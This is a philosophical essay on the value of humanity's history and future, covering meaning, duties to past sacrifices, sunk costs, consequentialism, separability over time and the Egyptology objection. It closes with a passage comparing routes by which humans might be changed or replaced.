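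Knutzen considers the objection that such meaning would be pointless. If people held up lights that formed a beautiful pattern visible only from space, and nobody ever saw it or benefited from it, they would have no reason to take part. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, aims at something valuable, is a collective achievement, gives meaning to the lives of those who take part, and is something people can identify with. The point about meaning in scientists' lives doesn't help much, because that meaning may already raise their welfare. The reply depends mainly on the claim that understanding nature is worthwhile even if it benefits nobody, which a committed welfarist will deny. Fanciullo, in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, argues more generally against counting humanity's existence as valuable in addition to the welfare of future lives.

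Collective meaning doesn't require humanity to have a mind or interests of its own. Knutzen compares it to a relay race lasting several lifetimes. Only the last runner crosses the finishing line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. A runner can want the team to win without believing that the team is a being distinct from its members. An early scientist can therefore share in a later success, even if a history, unlike a life, has no subject.

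### Masny's comparison with meaningful lives

Masny's 2025 reply, *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, takes up the comparison between a meaningful history and a meaningful life. Knutzen draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects that the person cares about. Masny leaves open whether a history can be meaningful in the same way, but argues that if it can, the reasons to prevent extinction differ in three respects from those Knutzen gives.

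First, projects that pass from one generation to the next don't run out when science is complete. Wolf's examples of meaningful lives include Cézanne's and Mother Teresa's as well as Einstein's, so collective meaning should also come from art and moral projects. Builders can finish the Sagrada Família, a Barcelona church begun more than 140 years ago, but people can go on making art indefinitely. Similarly, most countries have outlawed slavery, but enforcing those laws takes continuing effort.

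Second, the projects don't have to be under way. Knutzen accepts that if humanity had never taken on any projects with goals, there would be nothing bad about its extinction on this account. But on Wolf's view, a person whose life is meaningless has a reason to find something worthwhile to do. Masny infers that a passive humanity would likewise have a reason to start worthwhile projects, and therefore to survive long enough to start them.

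Knutzen could resist this by comparing projects to promises, as Masny does with conservation, but then starting a project would risk making history worse if it were left unfinished. On that view, if an asteroid had killed everyone in 1700, the start of the Scientific Revolution would have made history worse in one respect, which is hard to believe. It is more natural to count progress as a gain than an unfinished project as a loss. But if progress is a gain, extinction would deprive even a passive humanity of the chance to make progress, as Masny says.

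Masny's third point concerns Knutzen's criticism that the welfare-based view treats time and space alike, and so would rank a single generation above a trillion if the single one contained more happiness. Masny compares a history in which billions of people complete science in fifty years with one in which the same number, working just as hard, complete it in five thousand. The two histories seem equally meaningful. Someone might prefer progress in small steps to one giant leap, but a welfarist could just as well prefer happiness to be spread out over time.

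This argument is convincing about a project's duration, but the way its stages are related can still matter. Even in the fifty-year version, later researchers use earlier results, which makes that history different from one in which people reach the same results through unrelated lucky guesses. Knutzen's account can therefore remain a connection view, but it no longer gives a reason to prefer projects that span many generations.

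Masny concludes that meaning and welfare give similar reasons to prevent extinction, because both reasons are based on the good future humanity would lose. Knutzen could avoid this conclusion by giving up the comparison between histories and individual lives, but would then need a new argument that histories can be meaningful.

Masny's version also leaves out Bennett's idea that the past affects how much the future matters. Suppose mathematicians can either finish a half-proved theorem or, with the same effort, prove an equally important one from scratch. If only worthwhile activity from now on matters, the options are equally good. Anyone who would rather finish the old proof thinks the work already done matters too.

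### Whether past sacrifices create a duty

One reason to finish what earlier people began is that they gave something up for it. Knutzen is sceptical of this reason and sets it aside, but Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) defend it in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. They are responding to the principle that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, which seems to imply that if everyone alive freely agreed to let humanity die out, they would do nothing wrong. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that letting humanity die out would wrong the earlier people who sacrificed their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity.

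Their principle applies to people who make a great sacrifice, beyond their duty, because they reasonably judge that it will enable someone else to achieve a greater good. Failing to promote that good then wrongs the person who made the sacrifice. In the main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael as well as harmed himself.

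In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous, and that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. She also claims that nobody can betray a trust without a prior agreement. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they renovate their kitchen instead. She thinks they have betrayed no trust. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard discuss both objections and her claim about trust.

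Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but may be justified. In their sense, trusting people means expecting them to respond to moral reasons, not to obey one's wishes. Giving up a kitchen they badly want would also be a sacrifice, perhaps too much to ask of them. This reply makes the duty more flexible but also weaker. If wanting a better kitchen can justify setting the duty aside, many people's reasons for not having children could too.

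They respond to the ambiguity by treating how worthwhile a sacrifice is as a matter of degree, so that it can always become more worthwhile. How much people owe depends on how much difference they can make, how heavy the burden would be, and how readily they would bear such a burden anyway. Nobody has to accept a greater sacrifice than the original one. Treating worth as a matter of degree avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it means that later generations can never fully discharge the duty. The people who eradicated smallpox have already done an enormous amount of good, and it is hard to believe that they would still have a complaint if humanity died out peacefully in a million years.

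Kaczmarek and Beard acknowledge that they assume a good life benefits the person who lives it, even though that person would otherwise never have existed. They point out that most people think creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it. People are also grateful to those who prevented nuclear war during the Cold War, although many of them would never have been born if it had happened. The duty Kaczmarek and Beard argue for is owed to the dead, whose sacrifices would achieve less if there were no future people to benefit. They don't claim that anyone has a duty to create happy people for those people's own sake.

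The liver example may not apply to a last generation. Jeff destroys what Michael gave him, but a last generation could enjoy everything it inherited. Many of its ancestors also made their sacrifices for their children or their country, not for people a million years later.

### Honouring a sacrifice and throwing good money after bad

A duty to make past sacrifices worthwhile looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. *The 'sunk-cost fallacy'*, a 2006 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, gives the Vietnam War as an example. As casualties rose, people argued that withdrawing would devalue the lives already lost. The war continued, and thousands more people died. The article argues that the right question was whether the United States could still achieve its aims at a reasonable cost.

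Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) defends some actions that people usually call examples of the sunk cost fallacy. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), Kelly argues that people can reasonably want others' sacrifices to have contributed to something valuable. If those others can no longer finish their project, someone else can redeem their efforts by finishing it.

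In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen uses a similar idea to separate mistakes from reasonable choices. For Kauppinen, a past cost is sunk only if nothing the person does now or later will noticeably change its value for them. The price of a concert ticket is sunk because using the ticket wouldn't make it a better investment. But suppose a lawyer who once struggled with addiction can choose between two equally good jobs, one of which involves helping young addicts. That job would make his worst years useful, so he has some reason to prefer it.

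Kauppinen writes about what is good for a single person. Applying the distinction to other people's sacrifices also requires claiming that later events can change the value of what someone did before they died. Hersch and Weltman, who deny that later success makes an athlete's training more valuable, would reject this claim. Even those who accept it need some limit. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, says that Kelly still needs a theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. He gives a baseball team's $5 million contract with a player who could no longer hit as an example of one not worth redeeming. The team gained nothing by continuing to play him.

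Without a limit, the value of redeeming past losses can justify an endless series of failures. Suppose winning a war is worth 10 units, plus half a unit for every unit already lost, because victory would redeem the loss. Before each attempt, people expect to win with the losses shown, but they are defeated.

| Attempt | Lost so far | Value of winning | Cost of this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 8 |
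| Second | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 18 |

Each attempt seems worthwhile when it begins. Without the extra value, people would have stopped after the first attempt, because the second requires a sacrifice of 12 and winning is worth only 10. Kaczmarek and Beard's rule that nobody has to sacrifice more than the original person did doesn't prevent this, because each new soldier might risk only what the first soldiers risked while the total number of deaths keeps rising.

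Past losses might even count against continuing. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Pulling a lever is equally likely to stop it safely or to send it round a loop, where it kills one person and then heads for the five again. Suppose that saving five lives justifies causing one death but no more. If past deaths don't matter, it is permissible to pull the lever again however many people have already died. If one death uses up a fixed limit, it is impermissible to pull it again even when the only risk is that someone will lose a finger. Lazar proposes that the reason to save the five gets weaker as the deaths mount up, but never falls below a certain minimum. He mentions the idea that people should redeem earlier sacrifices, but doesn't pursue it. Uzan (2021), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, lists "Addition" as one of four positions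 in this debate.

Lazar discusses harm that people do to others, while Kaczmarek and Beard discuss sacrifices that people make themselves. That difference helps explain why past harms and sacrifices could count in opposite directions, but it is less helpful for war, which involves both.

Honouring a sacrifice is easiest to defend when the project is worth finishing for other reasons and finishing it would make use of what earlier people did. The half-proved theorem meets both conditions. In such cases, the sacrifice can be a reason to choose the project over an equally good one, or to put a little more effort into it. But such a modest duty adds little for people who already want humanity to survive for the sake of future happiness. It matters most to people who, like Bennett, think possible happiness is no reason to create anyone, and for them it may be too weak to require humanity to continue.

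### Whether it matters who finishes

Suppose a group of mathematicians dies out, leaving notes towards a proof. Somebody else may later prove the theorem, with or without their help.

| Who comes later | Do they use the notes? | Do the founders' efforts contribute to a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Students who finish the proof | Yes | Yes |
| Strangers who find the notes and finish the proof | Yes | Yes |
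| Strangers who use the notes for a different purpose | Yes | Yes, but not in the founders' own project |
| Strangers who prove the theorem from scratch | No | No |

Knutzen says that progress in science doesn't depend on particular people continuing the work, which puts the strangers who finish the proof on a par with the students. But someone has to build on what the founders did, and strangers who start from scratch don't. They reach the same goal, but the founders' work was superfluous, like the politician's years of toil before a lottery win. Kelly's idea of redemption implies the same conclusion, because it requires the earlier sacrifices to contribute to the result.

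Philosophers disagree about strangers who use the notes for another purpose. Dorsey thinks that people can benefit their past selves only by advancing projects or wishes they had at the time. Kauppinen disagrees and points to the recovering lawyer, who redeems his lost years even though he never meant them to help anyone. If this is also true between generations, successors could redeem human work by using it for purposes that no human had.

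The link with the founders seems less important when the project is a cure than when it is a theorem. Patients need the medicine to work, and hardly any of its value depends on whose notes led to it. Someone who let patients wait ten years so that the founders' heirs could finish the job would have their priorities badly wrong. The link can make one history better than another when the results are equally good and come equally soon, but it is hard to see how it could justify much delay.

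People may also disagree about whether strangers who use the notes are continuing the same history. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what people mean by "humanity" depends on what they value about humans. Someone who mainly values shared inquiry could count the strangers as part of the same team, while someone who values family descent would not.

### Whether completion is a good place to stop

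Progress-value has an end point, because once people have reached a goal they can't get any closer to it, whereas they can always add more happiness. Knutzen accepts that if humanity had no worthwhile goals left, this account would give no reason to prevent human extinction. Other reasons, such as the happiness of future people, could still apply.

That makes it better to stop at completion than just before it, but it doesn't give a reason to stop. Suppose every period of a history is at level 5, and completing a great project in the third period adds 3.

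| When the history ends | Sum of levels | Completion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two periods | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After three periods | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| After four periods | 20 | 3 | 23 |

Ending after two periods instead of three loses 8 units of value, while ending after three instead of four loses 5. So extinction is less bad once the project is complete, but continuing is still better. Stopping after the third period would be best only if something else counted against the fourth, such as a rule that gives great weight to endings. Such a rule can also imply that adding pleasant years to a happy life makes it worse.

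If Bennett is right that future happiness is no reason to continue, the fourth period adds nothing, and people would have no reason to go on unless they had found something new to do. They probably would have, since solving one scientific problem usually raises others. Knutzen allows for new projects, so humanity may always have something left to do. On Masny's broader view, there would be more to do even after science was complete, because people could still make art and would still have to maintain just institutions.

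## What outcome-based ethics gains and gives up by counting the path

Mathematicians who finish an old proof end up with the same theorem as mathematicians who prove it from scratch. If only outcomes matter, the two cases seem equally good, unless the outcome includes how people reached the theorem. The economist Amartya Sen thinks it should. *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) explains a distinction Sen draws in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000). A culmination outcome is the final result alone, while a comprehensive outcome also includes the actions, processes and choices that led to it.

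Sen's example is a presidential candidate who wants to win the election fairly. A fair victory and a stolen one have the same culmination outcome, because the candidate takes office either way, but their comprehensive outcomes differ. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could have eaten. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997), Sen adds that people's preferences may depend on who does the choosing. Someone might be glad to be given the last slice of cake but unwilling to take it.

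Qizilbash adapts another of Sen's examples, which starts from the fact that women tend to live longer than men when nobody discriminates against them. In one society without discrimination, a woman can expect to live to 77 and a man to 71. In another, discrimination against the woman brings both figures to 74. The total is 148 years in each society, but the second has the more equal distribution. Yet Sen's writings suggest that avoiding discrimination matters more here than equal life expectancy, and life expectancies alone don't show whether anyone was discriminated against.

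### What a consequentialist can now accept

Sen divided utilitarianism into three claims: an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome (consequentialism), the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off individuals are (welfarism), and the outcome with the larger total of welfare is better (sum-ranking). Sen had totals across people in mind, but the same division helps in analyzing totals across periods of time.

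Someone who ranks Rise (2, 5, 8) above Dip (5, 2, 8) gives up only the third claim, while someone who ranks Rise above Windfall, its lucky counterpart, gives up welfarism too. Both can remain consequentialists. If they describe outcomes as broadly as Sen does, they can count a theft as bad even if it leaves everyone as well off as a gift would have.

Counting more kinds of value makes outcomes harder to compare. If one future contains more welfare and in another humanity completes more of its great projects, there may be no fact about which is better overall. Sen thinks people can still choose rationally by picking an option that is not worse than any other, even if it isn't the best. If a third future has less welfare and fewer completed projects than the second, people should reject it, but they may choose either of the others. Sen points out that people often have to choose before they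 have finished judging their options.

### Whether such a theory rules anything out

To "consequentialize" a rival moral theory is to restate it as a form of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that consequentialists can rank outcomes by their overall goodness, their goodness for the person acting, or some combination of these and other things. Each ranking produces a different version of consequentialism.

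This flexibility makes consequentializing easy. We can restate any theory that permits at least one option in every situation by including each act in its own outcome and ranking every outcome that contains a permitted act above every outcome that contains a forbidden one. The restated theory permits exactly the same acts. The method works as well for an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on whistling on Tuesdays, as it does for a ban on lying. If anything may go into the outcome, we can infer almost nothing about what a theory forbids from the fact that it is consequentialist.

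Some philosophers believe that in tragic choices a person does wrong whatever they do. An outcome-based theory that counts the path rules this out when the person has a finite number of options and can rank them all, because at least one option then has an outcome that no other outranks. That is only a small restriction for a theory that was supposed to explain right and wrong.

A consequentialist can reply that the general form doesn't need to rule out much, because particular versions do. The conservation account, for instance, has definite implications about which declines are bad. The reply succeeds only if the ranking of outcomes has some support apart from the verdicts it is meant to explain. Someone who says that lying is wrong because it makes the outcome worse, and that it makes the outcome worse because lying is wrong, hasn't explained why lying is wrong. Masny's thought experiment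 about a god choosing between whole histories helps here, because the god can judge one history better than another without first deciding what anyone in it ought to do.

### One violation to prevent several

Most people think there are things nobody should do even to prevent two or more other people from each committing a comparable violation. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, calls a rule against doing such a thing an agent-centred restriction.

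Treating violations as bad outcomes doesn't produce a rule against committing one violation to prevent more. Suppose each theft subtracts 3 from the value of a history, and Ana can prevent Ben and Cara from stealing only by stealing something herself. The history loses 3 if she steals and 6 if she refuses. Raising the penalty to 100 only strengthens the case for stealing, since the losses become 100 and 200.

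One solution is to let each person rank outcomes differently. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives an example in which a ban on lying becomes the claim that each person should treat their own lies as infinitely bad. Ana's reason not to lie then outweighs any number of lies by other people. But she might be able to prevent two of her own future lies by lying now, so the ranking may also have to depend on the time. Portmore defends a solution of this general kind and thinks it handles restrictions more plausibly than the usual alternative, which treats them as limits on the pursuit of good outcomes.

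But personal rankings don't settle which history is better. Suppose only Ana steals in one history, and only Ben and Cara steal, once each, in another. If each person gives special weight to their own thefts, Ana ranks the second history higher, while Ben and Cara rank the first higher. Masny's god steals nothing in either history and needs a ranking that doesn't depend on who steals. On that ranking, two thefts are presumably worse than one. A consequentialist could use an impersonal ranking to compare histories and personal rankings to guide action, but then knowing which history is best wouldn't be enough to know what to do.

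The conservation account uses the impersonal kind of ranking. Suppose people's failures count for half the value of what they lose, and one generation can prevent its descendants from neglecting traditions worth 10 only by destroying a tradition worth 4. Destroying it counts as a loss of 2 and prevents a loss of 5. For buildings this trade seems sensible, since a city might demolish one old theatre to pay for the upkeep of three. It is more disturbing if the tradition is a minority's language and its speakers object, but mainly because of the wrong done to the speakers.

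### Humanity's future as an area

Sen would count a rule violation as part of the outcome, while Ord leaves it out of the calculation. Ord's framework measures only value, and he says that if morality includes personal freedoms or unbreakable rules unrelated to value, the framework doesn't cover them. On his approach, nobody can justify a violation just by counting violations, but it also leaves unclear how much value a rule can outweigh.

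Besides giving each contribution to value a date, the framework assumes that value is at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up. If v(t) is the value of humanity at time t, the present is time 0 and humanity's future ends at time T, then the value of that future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

The area under the curve of value over time equals the average level multiplied by the duration. The curve can include art, knowledge and the badness of inequality at a given time. But assigning each contribution to a time excludes views that depend on the whole population across time, such as the view that only the average well-being of everyone who ever lives matters.

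One benefit of counting the path is that people can compare some changes to the future without knowing much about its shape. Suppose humanity is now at level 5 and will be at level 8 when it ends. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) asks what would happen if people advanced all progress by a year, so each later level came sooner. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the sun, humanity skips a year at about 5 and gains one at about 8, for an improvement of about 3. If the end also comes a year earlier, perhaps because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, humanity loses a year at about 5. The peaks and troughs in between don't affect either result. Ord concludes that uncertainty about how humanity will end undermines the usual case for faster progress.

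The length of the future doesn't directly affect the value of this one-year advance either. By contrast, permanently raising the level by 0.1 would add 100 over a 1,000-year future and 1,000 over a 10,000-year future.

The calculation also starts from the present. Whether the Middle Ages were happy or miserable doesn't affect which future has the larger area, so nobody needs to find out before choosing. A theory that values the shape of a history may lose this convenience.

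### Two conditions on comparing histories

The additive view satisfies two formal conditions that help show what other views give up. One, permutation invariance, requires that rearranging the levels of a history never changes its value, so Rise, Fall (8, 5, 2) and Dip must be equally good. When the periods are generations, economists call this condition anonymity, because it makes no difference which generation has which level.

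The main argument for counting the path is that benefits should be treated equally whenever they occur. Like most moral philosophers, and economists such as Frank Ramsey, Ord refuses to give a benefit less weight just because it comes later. The same argument counts against giving it more weight for coming later.

Separability over time requires that the ranking of possible futures doesn't depend on how good the past was. Let p and q be two possible pasts, and f and g two possible futures. Then:

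V(p, f) ≥ V(p, g) if and only if V(q, f) ≥ V(q, g)

If future f is at least as good as future g after one past, it must be at least as good after any other.

Conditions like these leave few alternatives to addition. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) describes a result about populations that uses a stronger kind of separability, which applies to every individual and not only to the past and the future. The result also requires that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, that any two populations are comparable, that making people better off is an improvement, and that the ranking has no sudden jumps. Together, these assumptions imply that the value of a population is a sum with one term for each person.

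The sum can also use the square roots of the welfare levels instead of the levels themselves. This gives priority to those who are worse off, because raising someone from 2 to 3 then counts for more than raising someone from 7 to 8. If the same method is applied to periods, a steady history of 5, 5, 5 is better than Rise, by about 6.7 to 6.5. But Rise, Dip and Fall all score 6.5, because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum.

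Anyone who thinks the order of the levels matters in itself must reject permutation invariance. Whether they must also reject separability depends on how they think order matters.

### When a reward for improvement is only a set of weights

The simplest way to reward improvement is to add a bonus for the difference between the last level and the first:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + k(wₙ − w₁)

With k at one half, this is the formula used earlier for Nozick's preference for an upward slope. It seems to measure the direction of the whole history, but collecting the terms gives a different impression:

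V = (1 − k)w₁ + w₂ + … + (1 + k)wₙ

This formula is just a weighted sum that counts later goods for more, as Slote's view does. With k at one half, the weights for three periods are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so a point of welfare counts three times as much for the last generation as for the first. The formula breaks permutation invariance, since it ranks Rise above Fall. If k were 1, the first generation's welfare wouldn't count at all, and if k were 2, every extra point for that generation would make the history worse by a point.

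The formula still satisfies separability when every option includes some future. Suppose people can choose between a future at level 5 then 6 and a future at level 4 then 8. After a past at level 5, the first option scores 16.5 and the second 18.5. After a past at level 3, they score 15.5 and 17.5. The past adds the same amount to both options, so it can't affect which is better.

Ending the history now is an exception, because both the first and last levels would then come from the past. A history of a single period at 8 scores 8, and adding a second period at 2 lowers the score to 7. If the first period is at 2 instead, adding a second at 2 raises the score from 2 to 4. This matters when comparing human extinction with survival, since a future that is worth having after a poor past may count as worse than nothing after a rich one.

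### A bonus for never falling

Someone who cares about direction but doesn't want any generation's welfare to count for less could instead add a bonus of 3 to any history in which the level of welfare never falls. An extra point for any generation then adds exactly one point to the total, unless it creates or removes a fall. Here are the same two futures after each past.

| Past | Future | Sum | Does the level fall? | Value |
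|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 6 | 16 | No | 19 |
| 5 | 4, 8 | 17 | Yes | 17 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 14 | No | 17 |
| 3 | 4, 8 | 15 | No | 18 |

After a past at 5, the future of 5 and 6 wins by 19 to 17. After a past at 3, the future of 4 and 8 wins by 18 to 17. The people choosing have the same options in both cases, with the same effects on themselves and their descendants, and only the welfare of people already dead is different.

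Suppose the present generation has decided to live at 5 and leave its descendants 6, because it believes its ancestors lived at 5. Then historians discover that the ancestors lived at 3. On this rule, the present generation should cut its level to 4 so that its descendants can have 8. The discovery changes nothing for anyone alive or yet to be born, so it is hard to see why it should change the decision.

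### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers call this problem the Egyptology objection. Tarsney and colleagues credit the objection to McMahan and the Egyptian example to Parfit, who both used it against the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. Grill (2023) explains in *The Sum of Averages* that a new life raises the average welfare of everyone who has ever lived if it is better than the average life, and lowers it if it is worse. If the average so far is 5, having a child whose welfare will be 6 makes things better. But if Egyptologists find that the ancients were so well off that the average is actually 7, having the child makes things worse.

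Grill tries to save the average view by taking a separate average for the people born in each period and adding the averages. Ancient Egyptians then make no difference to the value of having a child today. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this avoids only the literal version of the objection. Someone in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child would still have had to consider how well off the Egyptians of their time were, even though neither people could have heard of the other. Being born at about the same time isn't enough to make one life relevant to another.

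The bonus for never falling faces an especially strange version of the objection. A single fall, however small or long ago, permanently disqualifies a history from the bonus, and the rule then ranks possible futures by their totals, just as the additive view does. Human history has already included falls, such as the Black Death, so the rule would make no difference to any real decision, although it would have made a great difference if nobody had ever suffered a setback.

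### How much of the past may count

Tarsney and colleagues don't think every breach of separability is equally bad. They give the example of someone who cares about inequality only between people in certain relationships, such as members of the same political community. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on the welfare of people the child won't affect. This may be wrong, but it isn't absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists about whether to have a child is, because the child will live among the people whose welfare counts.

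A defender of the shape view could similarly penalise each fall from one generation to the next, say by subtracting 2 for every point lost. After a past at 5, the future of 5 and 6 scores 11, and the future of 4 and 8 scores 10, because the fall from 5 to 4 takes 2 off its total of 12. After a past at 3, neither future involves a fall, so the second scores higher, by 12 to 11. The past still affects the decision, but only through the generation just before the choice, so the Egyptians no longer matter. It seems less odd to care whether people are worse off than their parents than whether they are worse off than the Egyptians. The defender still has to deal with Masny's mayfly generations, who live one after another but never meet. If being born in the same year doesn't connect two lives, being born just after someone dies doesn't either.

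In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) use a weaker condition than separability over time, called independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this condition, the welfare of people whose lives are over cannot affect the ranking, but the earlier years of living people can. In the working-paper version, Blackorby and colleagues argue that history must matter to this limited extent for a principle to be ethically acceptable. For example, if doctors can relieve the pain of only one of two patients, it may matter that one has already suffered for sixty years and the other has not.

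Violating separability is a less serious problem for the shape view when it concerns a single life than when it concerns humanity. If the past at 3 or 5 is a person's own childhood, it isn't strange for that person's plans to depend on it, but the same dependence is much harder to defend when the past belongs to people long dead.

Considering later periods can raise similar doubts about separability. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* calls one of the economist Tjalling Koopmans's separability conditions ethically questionable. Roughly, the condition requires that a comparison between the first two periods not depend on what comes later. But how much a poor generation should give up for the next one might reasonably depend on whether everyone after that will be rich anyway.

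Another reply is that the difference between additive and non-additive views may matter less in practice than it seems. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many non-additive views give nearly the same verdicts as some additive view when there are enough people whom a choice can't affect. The average view illustrates how this works. If N people already have an average of a, adding one person at level w changes the average by:

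(w − a) / (N + 1)

When N is very large, adding a few more people barely changes a or N. The total effect is therefore nearly the sum of what each person would contribute if added alone, and a life must exceed the level a to make things better. Tarsney and Thomas think the actual number of unaffected people may be large enough for this to matter.

The result doesn't remove the Egyptology objection, because the level a still depends on how well off past people were. It is also of little help to someone who penalises falls between generations, because the penalty for the latest fall is the same however long the past has been.

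### Improving a history by harming someone

The bonus for never falling has another implication that is harder to accept. Compare a history at levels 5, 4 and 5 with one at 4, 4 and 5. The first totals 14 and gets no bonus because it includes a fall. The second totals 13, but the bonus of 3 raises its score to 16. Lowering the first generation from 5 to 4 therefore makes the history better by 2, although one generation is worse off and nobody is better off.

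Critics of equality have long made a similar complaint, the levelling-down objection. If equality of welfare is good in itself, making the best-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps no one. Masny thinks the problem is that merely lowering someone's welfare produces another value, not just that someone loses welfare for the sake of that value, which any theory with several values allows. The view that an improving pattern is good in itself has the same defect.

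A smaller penalty for falls can prevent such changes from being improvements overall. If each point of fall subtracts only half a point, the history at 5, 4 and 5 scores 13.5 and the one at 4, 4 and 5 scores 13. As with the bonus for an upward slope, avoiding the penalty offsets only half of the lost welfare. Masny's complaint still applies to that half. The smaller penalty also doesn't restore separability, because the ranking of two futures can still depend on the past. After a past at 5, a future of 5 and 6 scores 11 and one of 4 and 7.2 scores 10.7. After a past at 3, the first still scores 11, but the second scores 11.2.

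### A decline in which everyone is better off

The conservation account faces a related challenge. Masny imagines Decline+, a declining history with the same people as Improvement but where everyone is better off. In the following example, people in Decline+ neglect traditions worth 8, and failures again count for half the value lost.

| | Improvement | Decline+ |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | Ana, 2 | Cara, 9 |
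| Second generation | Ben, 5 | Ben, 6 |
| Third generation | Cara, 8 | Ana, 3 |
| Sum | 15 | 18 |
| Penalty for neglect | 0 | 4 |
| Value | 15 | 14 |

Improvement comes out better even though all three people would be better off in Decline+. Many people will find that hard to believe. If a god chose Improvement, Ana, Ben and Cara could each complain that they had lost a point of welfare, and the god's only answer would be that the traditions had survived.

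Masny replies that the objection assumes that only welfare matters. If knowledge, art and conservation matter too, one history can be better than another even though everyone in it is worse off. Masny adds that the size of the differences matters, so Decline+ would be the better history if it were much better for people and only slightly worse for their traditions.

Another verdict that Tarsney and colleagues discuss shows what this reply achieves. Three people have welfare levels of 11, 21 and 31. Someone then lowers each level by one and delays the middle person's birth, moving them into the later generation. Grill's view adds up the generations' average welfare, so the total rises from 37 (26 + 11) to 45 (30 + 15). The change counts as a large improvement, although it only makes people worse off and moves a birth. Grill's view has no other value to weigh against their losses. The conservation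 account at least has one, and someone who thinks traditions matter apart from welfare can accept the trade.

Masny also argues that levelling down can't happen on the conservation account, because how much people conserve doesn't depend on how well off they are. Making someone poorer doesn't by itself preserve a language or a cathedral. This is right for most of what Masny wants people to conserve, but Masny also includes equality. If that means an equal distribution of welfare, people can preserve it by levelling down. Suppose two groups both have a welfare level of 5, and a discovery would raise one to 8 and leave the other at 5. Preventing that gain would preserve a valuable equality that would otherwise disappear. Masny can avoid this problem by saying that people should conserve equal status and respect, not equal welfare. But in Masny's example of Found Equality, people become equal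 by finding resources that mainly benefit the worst off, so Masny would need to explain how the resources change people's status as well as their welfare.

### Which views pay which cost

The table compares what the views imply about order, the past and harm. The last column shows whether, on each view, a history can become better overall when someone loses welfare and nothing else changes.

| View | Does order matter apart from events? | Does the past affect the ranking of futures? | Can merely harming someone help? |
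|---|---|---|---|
| Additive view | No | No | No |
| Later periods count for more | Yes | No | No |
| Sum plus half of (last minus first) | Yes | Only if ending now is an option | No |
| Bonus of 3 for never falling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half a point off for each point of fall | Yes | Yes, through the latest level | No |
| Conservation account | No | Yes, through what people inherit | Not if it excludes equal welfare |

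The conservation account satisfies a version of permutation invariance, because rearranging the levels makes no difference if people's failures stay the same. It breaks separability in a less troubling way than the bonus does. Whether people now can fail to keep a tradition depends on whether earlier people left them one, not on how happy those people were. Ancient Egypt can therefore affect what people ought to do today, such as whether they should demolish a pyramid, but few will find that absurd.

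The value of completing projects depends on the past in the same harmless way. Mathematicians have a reason to finish a half-finished proof whether its authors were cheerful or depressed. A duty to make earlier sacrifices worthwhile is more vulnerable, because its strength depends on how much people gave up. If historians found that the builders of an unfinished cathedral had been well paid and had enjoyed the work, the builders' descendants would have less reason to finish it. Defenders can compare the duty to a debt, which also depends on the past. But if a loan turns out to be smaller than everyone thought, the debtor owes less to a particular lender. It is much less clear that learning the builders sacrificed less should affect whether finishing the cathedral would make human history better.

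## Different ways for humanity to be changed or replaced with the same result

Future people may alter themselves until they belong to a different species, or may leave the world to artificial minds. Even if such a successor civilisation will exist in 2500 and will be equally good however it comes about, it may still matter how humanity is changed or replaced.

### Four routes to one civilisation

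In Choice, each generation freely makes small changes to itself and its children, until their descendants are no longer human in any ordinary sense. In Deception, people make the same changes because the companies selling the changes lie about their effects. In Force, the successors kill or displace humans and keep part of human culture. In Fresh Start, people freely stop having children, and machines that have learned nothing from humans build a civilisation of their own.

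Suppose too that total welfare is the same on every route. This is a strange assumption for Force, because others must gain exactly as much as its victims lose through suffering and lost years of life. It removes most of what makes conquest terrible. In any realistic comparison, the additive view implies that Force is far worse than Choice.

Routes with equal total welfare can have different welfare curves. Over three periods, welfare might run 5, 6, 8 under Choice and 7, 4, 8 under Force, for a total of 19 each. A shape view that subtracts half a point for every point of decline gives Choice 19 and Force 17.5. But it would subtract just as much for a crop failure that caused the same decline, so the penalty doesn't depend on violence. The table therefore assumes that the routes also have equal welfare in each period.

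| View | Choice | Deception | Force | Fresh Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint view | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Additive view | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Shape view | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
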